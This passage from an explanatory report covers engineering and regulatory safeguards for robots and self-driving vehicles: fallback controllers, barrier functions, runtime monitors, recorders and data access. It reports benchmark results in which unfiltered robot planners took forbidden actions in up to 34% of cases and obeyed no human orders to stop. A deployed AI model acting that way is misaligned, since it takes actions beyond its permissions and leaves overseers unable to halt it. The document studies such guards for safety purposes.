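An arm can therefore work at full speed when nobody is near, slow down as someone approaches, and stop only when the person is quite close. But the calculation protects only people who move no faster than the assumed speed. If the system keeps a gap of 1.09 metres and someone runs in at 2.5 m/s, the person and the arm would together cover 1.25 metres before the arm stopped, so they would collide.

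The part of the standard on robots themselves applies only in industrial settings (ISO, 2025). It does not cover robots made before the new edition came out, or robots used in places open to the public, such as a delivery robot on a city street.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027 and suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). An inspector can check a fixed speed more easily than a constantly changing distance, but a speed cap alone doesn't ensure that the robot stops before it touches someone.

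### Switching to a trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses two controllers. A complex one runs the machine most of the time because it performs better. A simple one, which engineers have verified, can keep the machine safe but may do little else. A decision module continually monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not take over safely.

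ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, uses the same idea under the name "run-time assurance". The complex function might be a neural network that chooses a drone's route, and the recovery function might make the drone hover, return or land.

The decision module has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area. The module checks its position every 0.1 seconds, the switch takes 0.2 seconds, and the fallback controller can brake at 5 m/s². The drone may travel 1.5 metres before the next check, 3 metres during the switch and 22.5 metres while braking. The module must therefore switch while the drone is still at least 27 metres from the boundary. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs about 32.6 metres and will overshoot the boundary by 5.6 metres, even though both controllers and the decision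 module worked as designed.

A designer could switch at 40 metres to allow for the wind, but then the drone could not do useful work near the boundary. To set the threshold, the designer has to decide how strong a wind to plan for, much as someone has to decide how hard the vehicle ahead might brake when using the safe-distance formula for cars.

NVIDIA describes a lorry-loading system that falls back on the forklift's own safety equipment. A driverless forklift inside a trailer may treat the walls and cargo as obstacles and slow to a crawl. Cameras in the building therefore check the loading area for people. If there are none and the forklift is inside the trailer, the system turns off the forklift's onboard safety functions so that it can work faster. The system turns them back on when a worker enters, or when steam or a failed light makes the camera images unreliable. It also discards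 reports that arrive too late.

The certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, but NVIDIA's description gives no figures for how often the cameras miss a person or fail to recognise a bad image. Those figures matter because a worker the cameras miss would also lose the protection of the forklift's own sensors.

### Slowing down near a boundary

Switching controllers can be abrupt. A control barrier function can instead slow a robot gradually as it nears a limit. The function's value is positive while the robot is inside the limit and zero at the edge. For a robot approaching a wall, this value can be the margin h, which is the distance to the wall minus the smallest gap allowed.

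The rule is that the margin may not shrink faster than a constant, α, times the margin itself. In symbols, ḣ + αh ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. If the robot is heading straight for the wall at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the rule becomes:

v ≤ α·h

With α = 2 per second and 0.5 metres of margin, the robot may move at up to 1.0 m/s. At 0.25 metres the maximum speed is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.05 metres it is 0.1 m/s. The maximum speed is zero when the margin is zero, so a robot that always follows the rule never crosses the limit.

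A safety filter can apply this rule to any planner by choosing the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed. With half a metre left, the filter would leave a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s unchanged but reduce 1.4 m/s to 1.0 m/s. It would not need to reduce the robot's speed along the wall, because that motion does not change the margin.

The proof assumes that the filter recalculates the limit continuously. If it recalculated only every 0.6 seconds, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s could travel 0.6 metres between calculations and use up the half-metre margin. Real controllers run much faster. According to Beijing Daily, the Chinese standards require a humanoid to update data on its joints and posture at least 200 times per second and to calculate its whole-body motion in no more than 20 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s covers 2 centimetres in 20 milliseconds.

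The proof also holds only if the robot can slow down as quickly as the rule requires. At 1.0 m/s with α = 2, it must start braking at 2 m/s². On a wet floor where it can brake at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 62.5 centimetres to stop and overruns the margin by 12.5 centimetres. Setting α = 1 would halve the permitted speed at that point, and the robot would need to brake at only 0.5 m/s². Designers can also build the braking limit into the barrier function itself, but they still have to know how slippery the floor might be.

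### What if the sensors are wrong?

All three methods rely on measurements of the robot's position and surroundings, so errors in those measurements can make them fail, just as a geofence can fail when the robot's estimate of its position is wrong.

In an example from Or, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a safety margin of 0.2 metres. It covers 0.3 metres before it starts to brake and 0.45 metres while braking, so with the margin it needs 0.95 metres of clear space. If an obstruction blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear space, it should slow down or stop, even if an old map shows a clear aisle. If the safety controller accepts the map, the robot will drive on without any warning or software error, which Or calls a "silent failure".

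A controller can account for measurement error by allowing a movement only if it would be safe in every position the measurements could plausibly indicate. As a sensor gets less reliable, the range of possible positions grows and the controller allows fewer movements. This works only if the designer has estimated the errors properly. The calculation will still omit a glass door that the robot's sensors can't detect and its map doesn't show.

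A camera and a laser scanner can both miss glass, but an ultrasonic sensor may detect it. The controller may therefore need another kind of sensor as well as a second processor.

### Blocking commands that conflict

Some limits apply to combinations of actions that would each be safe alone. A mobile robot may be safe unfolding its arm while parked or driving with the arm folded, but it could hit someone if it unfolds the arm while driving. If separate programs control the wheels and the arm, each may lack the information needed to prevent this.

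Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, tested a way to enforce such rules in ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots. ROS 2 handles longer jobs, such as driving to a destination, as "actions", in which one program sends a goal and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. Paltrinieri and Ferrando put a monitor between the two programs to check each message against a set of rules.

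If a new goal would break a rule, the monitor rejects it on behalf of the receiving program. It can't discard the goal silently, because the program that sent it would keep waiting for a response. If the receiving program has already accepted the goal, the monitor has to send that program a cancel request, because hiding the progress reports would not stop the robot from moving.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper. They set three rules: the robot could start driving only with its arm in one of two compact positions, and while driving it could not accept new commands to move the arm or open the gripper. In one scenario, the robot received a command to extend its arm during a five-metre drive. In the other, it was carrying a box and, after two metres, received a command to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot extended its arm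 in the first scenario and dropped the box in the second. With the monitor, it rejected both commands and kept driving to its destination.

The demonstration is useful but covers only two cases. The arm was in a permitted position whenever the robot began to drive, so the tests did not show the monitor preventing the robot from setting off. The rules also seem to leave a gap. If a parked robot accepts an order to unfold its arm, and an order to drive arrives before the arm has moved noticeably, the arm still counts as folded, so the robot may start driving while the arm unfolds. A fourth rule, against driving off during an arm movement, would close this gap.

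Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the monitor's delays separately, using very short computing jobs instead of robot movements. In the simplest set-up, the monitor added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Across all 7,600 combinations of settings, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds with the monitor and 0.9 seconds without it.

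An extra 20 milliseconds hardly matters at the start of a drive that lasts several seconds, but it would be too long for a joint controller that sends a command every millisecond. The delay could also be longer in practice, because the test ran only one action at a time and used a checker that approved everything without evaluating any rules.

### Guards around learned models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "move to the target pallet", into movement commands. Checking this instruction for harmful content would not protect anyone, because the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from how the robot carries it out.

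In a review of eleven areas of research relevant to guarding such models, Or found that none supplied a complete check between the model and the motors. According to Or, a guard should check, among other things, whether the robot's picture of its surroundings is reliable, whether the movement is physically safe, whether local rules allow it, and what the robot should do if the guard blocks the movement. This specification is sensible, but it does not show that a guard built to it would work.

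Some test results exist for guards on other kinds of robot planners. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) ran four planners through 125 simulated household scenarios with injected problems such as forbidden actions, degraded sensors, failed grasps, mid-task software upgrades, and human orders to stop or do something differently.

One planner only tried to complete its tasks. Another was the same planner with a filter that checked permissions and software versions, detected changed conditions, limited attempts at recovery and kept a log. The other two imitated published designs. In SayCan, a language model suggests actions and a scoring function estimates whether the robot can perform them. In Code as Policies, a language model writes a program to control the robot.

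| Planner | Unauthorised share of actions, in tests with forbidden actions | Human orders obeyed, in tests with such orders | Tasks completed, in all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Without the filter | 34.1% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Imitation of SayCan | 4.7% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Imitation of Code as Policies | 34.1% | 40% | 88.0% |

The imitation of SayCan took few forbidden actions because those actions were often unfamiliar, and its scoring function rated unfamiliar actions as unlikely to succeed. It had no representation of permission, and it did not follow any human order. An inspector who looked only at its rate of forbidden actions would probably think it was much easier to control than it was.

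The planner completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks with the filter than without it. Almost half of that difference came from the scenarios with human orders, where a robot that obeys an order to stop often can't finish its task. Part of the drop therefore resulted from the filter working as intended.

The filter also detected every software upgrade and never violated the new permissions afterwards. Without it, the same planner detected 40% of upgrades and violated the new permissions in half of the cases.

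Qin and colleagues did not test a physical robot. They proposed tests of fleets, and of whether rules that work in simulation still work at a real site, but did not run them. They also suggest that a vision-language-action model could take part if an external checker screened its output, but none of the four planners was such a model. They wrote both the permission rules and the filter that followed them, so the filter's perfect score on forbidden actions is not very surprising. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that robots with high scores cause fewer incidents in real use.

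### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power and applying the brakes is usually a good fallback for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. Agility Robotics reports that an earlier version of its humanoid Digit relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell over if it lost communication with that controller. The safeguard therefore created a new danger, because a falling robot can injure someone standing beside it.

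A category 0 stop cuts a machine's power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest before cutting power. Agility Robotics gave its humanoid robot Digit a category 1 stop. The motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

The fallback is harder to verify for a humanoid robot, which has to keep its balance while it stops, perhaps with a load in its hands. Simplex relies on a fallback that is much simpler than the main controller, but a humanoid's fallback needs the joint sensors, motors and balancing software to keep working until the robot has stopped in a stable position. If one of those parts caused the emergency, a controlled stop may be impossible.

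Earlier versions of Agility's humanoid robot Digit had to work behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company designed its newest model, Digit 5, to work near people without barriers. The report adds that humanoids with legs are less predictable and pose a greater safety risk near people than similar machines on wheels. When Digit 5 detects someone, it can move out of the way, stand still or sit down (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*, 2026).

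Sitting down makes a fall less likely, but it takes time. If a humanoid took two seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres in that time. The robot would have to detect people from much further away than the arm in the earlier example, or be safe to touch while sitting down. NVIDIA says that Agility is having Digit's safety software and AI components inspected before final certification by an outside body.

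When a self-driving car can't continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. If the steering has failed, stopping in its lane may be the best the car can do. If only one camera has failed, it may be safer to drive slowly to a lay-by or a side street.

A car that stops in its lane can endanger the people behind it. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop. If a self-driving car has stopped just past a bend and the driver first sees it from 80 metres away, they will hit it unless they have room to swerve. On a city street, a stopped car may instead hold up buses and ambulances, as some of Waymo's robotaxis did during a blackout in San Francisco. If the car can't continue until a person drives or retrieves it, the stop is called an immobilisation.

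Reaching a better place to stop requires equipment that still works after a failure. A car that has to reach the side of the road needs steering, brakes, power and some view of the traffic for perhaps another 20 seconds, so its maker may have to install backups for each of them. A car that only stops in its lane needs much less backup equipment.

### A standard for robots that balance

The international safety standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished. In the proposal for it, ISO noted that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excluded such machines, and that its standards for industrial robots did not deal with the risks of a robot moving around. The new standard covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to robots with two legs, four legs or balancing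 wheels.

The project was a working draft in June 2025. *prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives January 2026 as the start of work on a European version. By June 2026, ISO had opened a consultation on a committee draft, whose requirements experts can still change. National standards bodies normally have to vote on a later draft before ISO publishes a standard. Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026, so its customers can't yet ask for a certificate of compliance with a published ISO standard for robots of this kind.

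*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes a separate international standard for testing how well legged robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well on these tests and still be dangerous to stand next to.

ISO 25785-1 will cover the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into workplaces. Both parts concern industrial robots. The first defines an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is excluded or restricted, so it would not cover a humanoid that serves customers in a shop.

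## What must vehicles and robots record, and who may read it?

A controller can keep a vehicle within a limit without recording that it did so. Governments first required recorders in cars so that investigators could reconstruct crashes, and the rules for self-driving vehicles still reflect that purpose. They require a detailed record of a collision but much less information about an ordinary trip, even if the vehicle broke a speed limit.

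### Two kinds of recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed and whether the driver was braking. UN Regulation 160 sets out what the recorder in a car or van must do. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes from the recorded data the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash. This protects drivers' privacy, but investigators need other evidence to establish which crash the data describes. If a car has had two minor collisions in a month, the recording alone may not show which one it belongs to.

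A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when an automated driving system (ADS) was active and what happened while it was. The *DSSAD guidance document*, a UN working group paper posted on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes two types of data. One is a list of timestamped events, such as the system switching on or off, the vehicle leaving its operational design domain (ODD), or the system falling back to a safer state. The other is a continuous recording around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movements and sensor data.

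Suppose the school-day closure of Mill Street also applies to robotaxis, and one of them hits a cyclist there. Its DSSAD might contain these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:22:10 | Automated driving system switched on |
| 8:39:51 | Vehicle left its ODD |
| 8:39:53 | System began a fallback |
| 8:40:05 | Collision detected |

The EDR would show the car's speed and when it braked, but not that software was driving or that the street was closed. The DSSAD could show both, but the 8:39:51 entry would exist only if the maker had treated the closed street as outside the ODD and the car's map included the closure.

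Who is responsible can also depend on the record. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary from the British transport research company TRL, explains that a DSSAD can confirm whether the system was in control at the time of an incident. If it was, the company authorised in Britain to answer for the system would be liable, rather than the person in the car.

A DSSAD would be less useful for the parent's complaint about speeding in the earlier example. If a self-driving car passed a school 15 km/h too fast and hit nobody, the DSSAD would show that the system was on. But it might not show the car's speed, because nothing had triggered a detailed recording.

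### What do the 2026 UN rules require?

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement on type approval, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Their contents are identical, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

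According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Pavement delivery robots are outside these categories.

Records are especially important under these rules because the rules set few numerical tests. A co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An authority that has not tested a vehicle against a fixed threshold depends more on evidence of how it drives after release.

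The recorder must save camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The drafters had agreed to make images mandatory, but the relevant field in the draft was blank until a correction in April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images should usually show how a dangerous situation developed as well as the impact.

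Images also help when a driving system keeps no list of the objects it detected. In many systems, one program lists the objects around the car and another decides how to drive. A recorder can store that list, and investigators can check whether it included a cyclist. An end-to-end system, which uses a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands, may never produce such a list, but recorded images still let a person judge whether the cyclist was visible. The European Commission submitted a separate proposal on recording for end-to-end systems in March 2025, and the working group did not approve definitions for "detected objects" until February 2026.

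Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, reports that the recorded data must be retrievable through an electronic interface in standard formats, and that the maker must explain how to interpret it. The draft also requires the data to be protected against unauthorised access and manipulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that the interface should follow a publicly available standard, whether the data is stored in the vehicle or on a remote server.

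### When do the rules take effect?

News reports gave different dates for Regulation 185's entry into force. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, an article on the European automated-vehicle website Connected Automated Driving, gave an estimate of "approximately one month". CTV News quoted François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, who expected it in January 2027.

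The official notice supports Guichard. The United Nations sent the regulation to the countries in the 1958 Agreement on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). They have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, which should be about 30 January 2027. It could not have entered into force in late July 2026, because the period for objections had not yet begun.

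GTR 26 has no equivalent date. The June vote established it, but it binds nobody until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country is expected to start that process and must give written notice if it decides it cannot adopt the rules. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations, although it may influence what American regulators expect from manufacturers. A robotaxi company that operates only in the United States may therefore never be legally required to install the recorder the GTR describes.

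### Should a near miss trigger a recording?

A recorder that saves detailed data only after a collision misses close calls. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. If a self-driving car is 12 metres behind a van and closing at 8 m/s, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the recorder would save the event even if the car then braked in time.

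Choosing the threshold is hard, and so is choosing how to measure the gap. Suppose two cars approach each other in neighbouring lanes, each at 50 km/h. They close at about 28 m/s, so when they are 28 metres apart the time to collision appears to be one second, yet they pass safely. A trigger that used only straight-line distance would go off for almost every oncoming car on a two-way street. A trigger that used predicted paths would avoid this, but it would depend on the prediction software, and a bad prediction could be the cause of the near miss.

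GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* shows how quickly the debate progressed. OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, submitted a position on the trigger on 31 October 2025. SAE International commented on thresholds on 26 November. By 2 December, the Commission had produced further versions, including one that covered both "Euclidean" (straight-line) and predicted time to collision.

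Crash recorders in lorries and buses can save data when the vehicle brakes suddenly, when a safety system acts, or when the vehicle makes its last stop. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA opposed these triggers, arguing that none reliably indicates a crash. They said sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle has to keep the recordings for several months. They preferred a detected collision as the trigger, possibly together with a signal from the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

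Recordings of near misses can fill a vehicle's storage. Suppose a lorry brakes sharply ten times a week and saves 14 seconds of images each time. After six months it has 260 recordings, or about an hour of images from each camera. If it has room for only 50 recordings, each one lasts five weeks before a new one replaces it, and a few busy days could erase something an investigator needed. This is a reason to add storage, or to lock important recordings so that nothing can overwrite them, but it doesn't justify leaving near misses unrecorded.

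The working group left near misses for a second phase. According to the notes of its March 2026 meeting, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, members still needed to clarify what a near miss is and how recording it would improve safety. Until they agree, the UN rules will provide much better evidence about crashes than about the risky driving that comes before them.

### Ten readings per second or two?

At the March 2026 meeting, the same working group also argued about whether a crash recorder should take readings twice per second (2 Hz) or ten times per second (10 Hz). Industry representatives opposed 10 Hz because of the burden of implementing it. Regulators supported it because they needed the detail to reconstruct accidents, and the group chose 10 Hz.

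Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and starts braking 0.65 seconds before impact. A 2 Hz recorder shows the brakes off 1 second before impact and on 0.5 seconds before, so an investigator can tell only that braking began somewhere within a stretch of about seven metres. A 10 Hz recorder narrows that stretch to 1.4 metres, which could be enough to show whether the car reacted as soon as a pedestrian stepped out or noticeably later.

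A five-second recording of speed needs about 50 values instead of 10, which is little extra data. The burden on manufacturers probably comes more from redesigning and retesting the recorder and the parts that supply its readings.

The decision does not yet bind anyone. It is part of a revision of the crash-recorder rules that the group has scheduled for March 2027, with another revision scheduled for November 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. The group has also put off deciding whether self-driving vehicles need an EDR with special requirements, because it first wants to see how far the DSSAD already covers them.

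The right recording period depends on what investigators want to know. For a rollover, the group agreed to record from 2.5 seconds before the event to 0.3 seconds after it. For driver drowsiness warnings, OICA and CLEPA proposed going back 600 seconds, since drowsiness develops slowly. Their proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs lists, would also have crash recorders store time to collision when automatic emergency braking acts. Storing time to collision is easier than using it to trigger a recording, because the emergency braking has already started the recording.

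### What must manufacturers report?

Each recorder covers only one vehicle. To show authorities what is happening across thousands of vehicles, the UN rules also require manufacturers to track the safety of their vehicles after release and report to authorities, a duty called in-service monitoring and reporting. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft GTR: manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends.

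Manufacturers objected to the thresholds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for the US car industry, pointed out that an injury counts if someone receives "medical attention", which could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy. A collision can also count if the vehicle has to be towed, and a self-driving car may be unable to drive after minor sensor damage. The Alliance wants thresholds that match the Standing General Order, under which NHTSA already requires companies to report certain crashes.

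The bandage example is a fair criticism. The towing example is weaker, because a car that can't move after a scrape may block a lane until somebody retrieves it. A city has good reason to want to know how often that happens.

Consumer Reports wants companies to give more context in their reports by stating whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether a relevant system failed, and whether a remote worker was helping. It also wants them to report exposure, such as the miles the fleet drove with the system on, because a crash count alone can't show whether a fleet is safe. California's reporting rules, discussed in a later section, cover some of the same information.

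A reportable failure is harder to define when there has been no collision. The draft guidance covers declines in a system's driving within its ODD that present an unreasonable risk. One proposed edit, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would delete a reference to "identified reduction in safety margins". Suppose an update causes a fleet to follow other cars at 34 metres instead of 40, with no crashes so far. The edit would remove a clear reason to report the change and give the manufacturer more room to decide that the risk is still reasonable.

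These duties are ahead of common practice. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described safety assessment of self-driving vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". It introduced CERTAIN, an EU-funded project that is building a monitoring and reporting system because periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for this technology.

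The drafters expect to change the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group's list of future work includes improvements to the DSSAD and to in-service reporting. It also includes remote assistance, which the first version does not address. If a robotaxi crossed a solid line because a remote worker told it to, an investigator who could see only the car's movements might blame the software.

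### The EU and China

The European Union had rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN did. In Regulation 2022/1426 (original text on EUR-Lex), it set requirements for approving their driving systems and promised later rules for vehicles made in unlimited numbers. The regulation's original list of events to record covers more about remote help than the UN rules do. It includes the vehicle's requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs, as well as collisions, failures and emergency manoeuvres. The entries on remote operation would show the investigator in the example that a person gave the instruction to cross the line.

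China's mandatory standard for automated driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year before Regulation 185 is due to. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at a UN meeting that month, China's representative described a national regulation on automated driving that builds on the draft GTR and adds "more detailed provisions".

A rule that states exactly which signals to save, and how often, may require makers to build and test different recorders for different markets. But it also lets an inspector compare recordings from two makers. If each maker chooses what to save, the recordings may differ too much for a useful comparison.

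### What must robots record?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers industrial robots and autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, but not cars. Its logging duties mainly concern software.

A machine must be able to show, at any time and in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely. It must collect evidence when someone changes that software or its settings, whether or not the person had permission. Its control system must also log interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market. The log must remain available for five years after the upload.

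The regulation adds a requirement for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as robots that continue to learn in use. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year.

If a driverless forklift of this kind injures a warehouse worker and the authority begins to investigate 18 months later, the log should still show which version of the safety software the forklift was running, but the data on why it failed to stop may have been deleted six months earlier. If the forklift does not learn in use, the duty to record safety decisions does not apply to it.

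The regulation does not require anything like the continuous recording that a DSSAD makes around a crash. The robot arm in the previous section had to keep 1.09 metres from a person. Its log could show that someone had changed the software that calculates this distance, but not necessarily how close the arm came to anyone. An employer who wants to know that would have to ask for a machine that records it.

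The regulation also allows these logs to be used only to show that the machine conforms to the safety requirements, and only after a national authority makes a reasoned request. It gives no right of access to a city inspector who wants to know whether a delivery robot was speeding, or to an injured worker.

### Who may read the records?

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations and emergency medical care. This works reasonably well for a family car but poorly for a robotaxi, because the robotaxi's owner may be the company under investigation. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi has no recorder of their own and may have to sue to get the robotaxi's data.

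Under the UN drafts, a person in a car with manual controls could see on its display whether the automated system had been switched on or off. The draft guidance restricts access to the times of those events, to comply with data protection law. A driver could therefore show a police officer that the system had been on, but the driver and the officer might need the restricted times to establish that it was on when the car ran a red light.

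For police and regulators, the draft GTR refers to access by "authorized entities". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft does not define who they are, what legal process they must follow, or what would stop them from misusing the data. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, so police can't assume they may download a car's records whenever they like. The Alliance is also concerned that a car's display could reveal where the car has been. The objection about access seems right, because leaving access undefined makes disputes likely after serious crashes, when investigators most need the data quickly. The UN group planned further guidance on access for July 2026.

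Local authorities are also concerned that national rules could keep them from getting the data. Consumer Reports argues that federal reporting rules should be a minimum, and that states and cities should remain free to collect the data they need to oversee vehicles on their own streets. If reports went only to the national regulator, a city inspector handling a complaint about one robotaxi would have to ask that regulator for help.

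AAMVA (2026), which represents the authorities that license drivers and vehicles in North America, proposes an international database where authorities would share cases in which vehicles repeatedly broke traffic laws or left their ODD, and manufacturers would document software updates. The public would see each manufacturer's overall safety figures, including near misses and traffic violations. A database like this could reveal that the same software was making the same mistake in several countries. It would need common definitions first, because otherwise a company with a broad definition of "near miss" would look more dangerous than one with a narrow one.

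### Trade secrets and lawsuits

The Alliance also warns that the GTR would expose companies' secrets. A safety case explains design choices and test methods that took years to develop. Reports to authorities would reveal how a fleet performs and why its vehicles failed. Each regulator, laboratory or outside reviewer that handles this material could leak it. The Alliance wants authorities to request only what they need, sign confidentiality agreements and publish only redacted versions.

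AAMVA asks for public summaries of safety cases "with appropriate protection of confidential business information", so both it and the Alliance accept that regulators will see some things that the public will not. They disagree about how much companies should have to hand over and who should review safety cases. AAMVA wants independent third parties to review every safety case, while the Alliance wants to allow reviewers from within the company if they are sufficiently separate from the team that built the system.

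The trade-secret argument is stronger for some records than for others. A full safety case could help a competitor, but a competitor would probably gain much less from knowing that a car entered a junction at 43 km/h with its self-driving system on and braked 0.8 seconds before a crash. A regulator could give safety cases strong protection and still make basic facts about crashes and violations easy to obtain.

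The Alliance also worries about lawsuits, a problem that redaction would not solve. American courts let people who sue a company demand a great deal of its internal material, and the safety case, incident reports and DSSAD data would give them a large body of evidence. The Alliance says this evidence, combined with absolute requirements such as the rule that an ADS "shall not cause collisions", could create an "unprecedented legal burden". It wants protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court.

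This has some merit, because engineers may write less frankly about a weakness if they expect a lawyer to read their words to a jury. But the person suing may have no other way to prove that the company knew about the weakness. A narrower protection could cover engineers' opinions and leave the recorded facts available to both sides. Despite its objections, the Alliance urged the US government to vote for the GTR.

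### Location data and the Los Angeles scooters

Checking a limit often requires knowing where a vehicle went, but that data can also reveal where a person lives, works or worships. A dispute over rental scooters in Los Angeles tested how much of this data a city may collect.

The Los Angeles Department of Transportation required scooter companies to share trip location data as a condition of their permits. The data did not include riders' names. Justin Sanchez, a scooter rider, sued the city, arguing that someone could identify a rider from where trips began and ended, and that collecting the data without a warrant was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment.

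In *Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of Sanchez's lawsuit. The court reasoned that riders had knowingly given their location to the scooter company, so they could not reasonably expect it to remain private from the city. It also distinguished a scooter rented for a single trip from a mobile phone, which its owner carries nearly everywhere. Sanchez had also sued under a California electronic privacy law, but the court held that the law did not allow this kind of lawsuit.

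The decision helps a city that wants data from delivery robots, because the operator accepts the conditions when it applies for a permit and there is no rider to track. The reasoning applies less well to a self-driving car that one person owns. Such a car goes home every night, and a year of its trips would reveal about as much as a phone's location history. The decision also doesn't settle what to do about cameras, because a pedestrian whom a robotaxi films has not rented anything or agreed to share anything.

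A city can reduce the loss of privacy by requesting less data. To enforce the closure of Mill Street, it needs to know which robots entered the street during the closed hours. To enforce the speed cap there, it also needs their speeds. It does not need their delivery addresses. The operator could send only the readings from Mill Street and keep the rest for a few weeks in case of a complaint, but the city would then have to trust the operator to select the right readings.

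## How can an inspector know that a record is true and complete?

Suppose the operator of the delivery robots sends the city its readings from Mill Street for Tuesday morning, and the highest speed is 5.8 km/h. The inspector could doubt this file for four reasons. Someone may have changed a reading. Someone may have deleted one, or the robot may never have saved it. The readings may come from a different robot, or from software that the city never approved. Or the operator may not have sent all its readings.

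Engineers have good methods for detecting altered records and for tracing a record to a machine. These methods help much less when a company keeps a sound record but does not hand it over, or does not point out what it shows. That was the main problem in two American crash cases, one involving the robotaxi company Cruise and the other Tesla.

### Detecting a changed entry

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one character produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, software calculates each log entry's code from that entry and the previous entry's code, so each code depends on the whole log up to that point.

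Real hash functions take too many steps to work through by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. The code starts at 100. For each entry, the toy function multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the speed in tenths of a km/h, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the robot's true speeds were 5.8, 6.4 and 5.5 km/h, and someone changes the 6.4 to 5.9 to hide the speeding.

| Time | True speed (km/h) | Original code | Speed after the change (km/h) | Recalculated code |
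|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | 5.8 | 758 | 5.8 | 758 |
| 8:40:10 | 6.4 | 370 | 5.9 | 365 |
| 8:40:20 | 5.5 | 645 | 5.5 | 610 |

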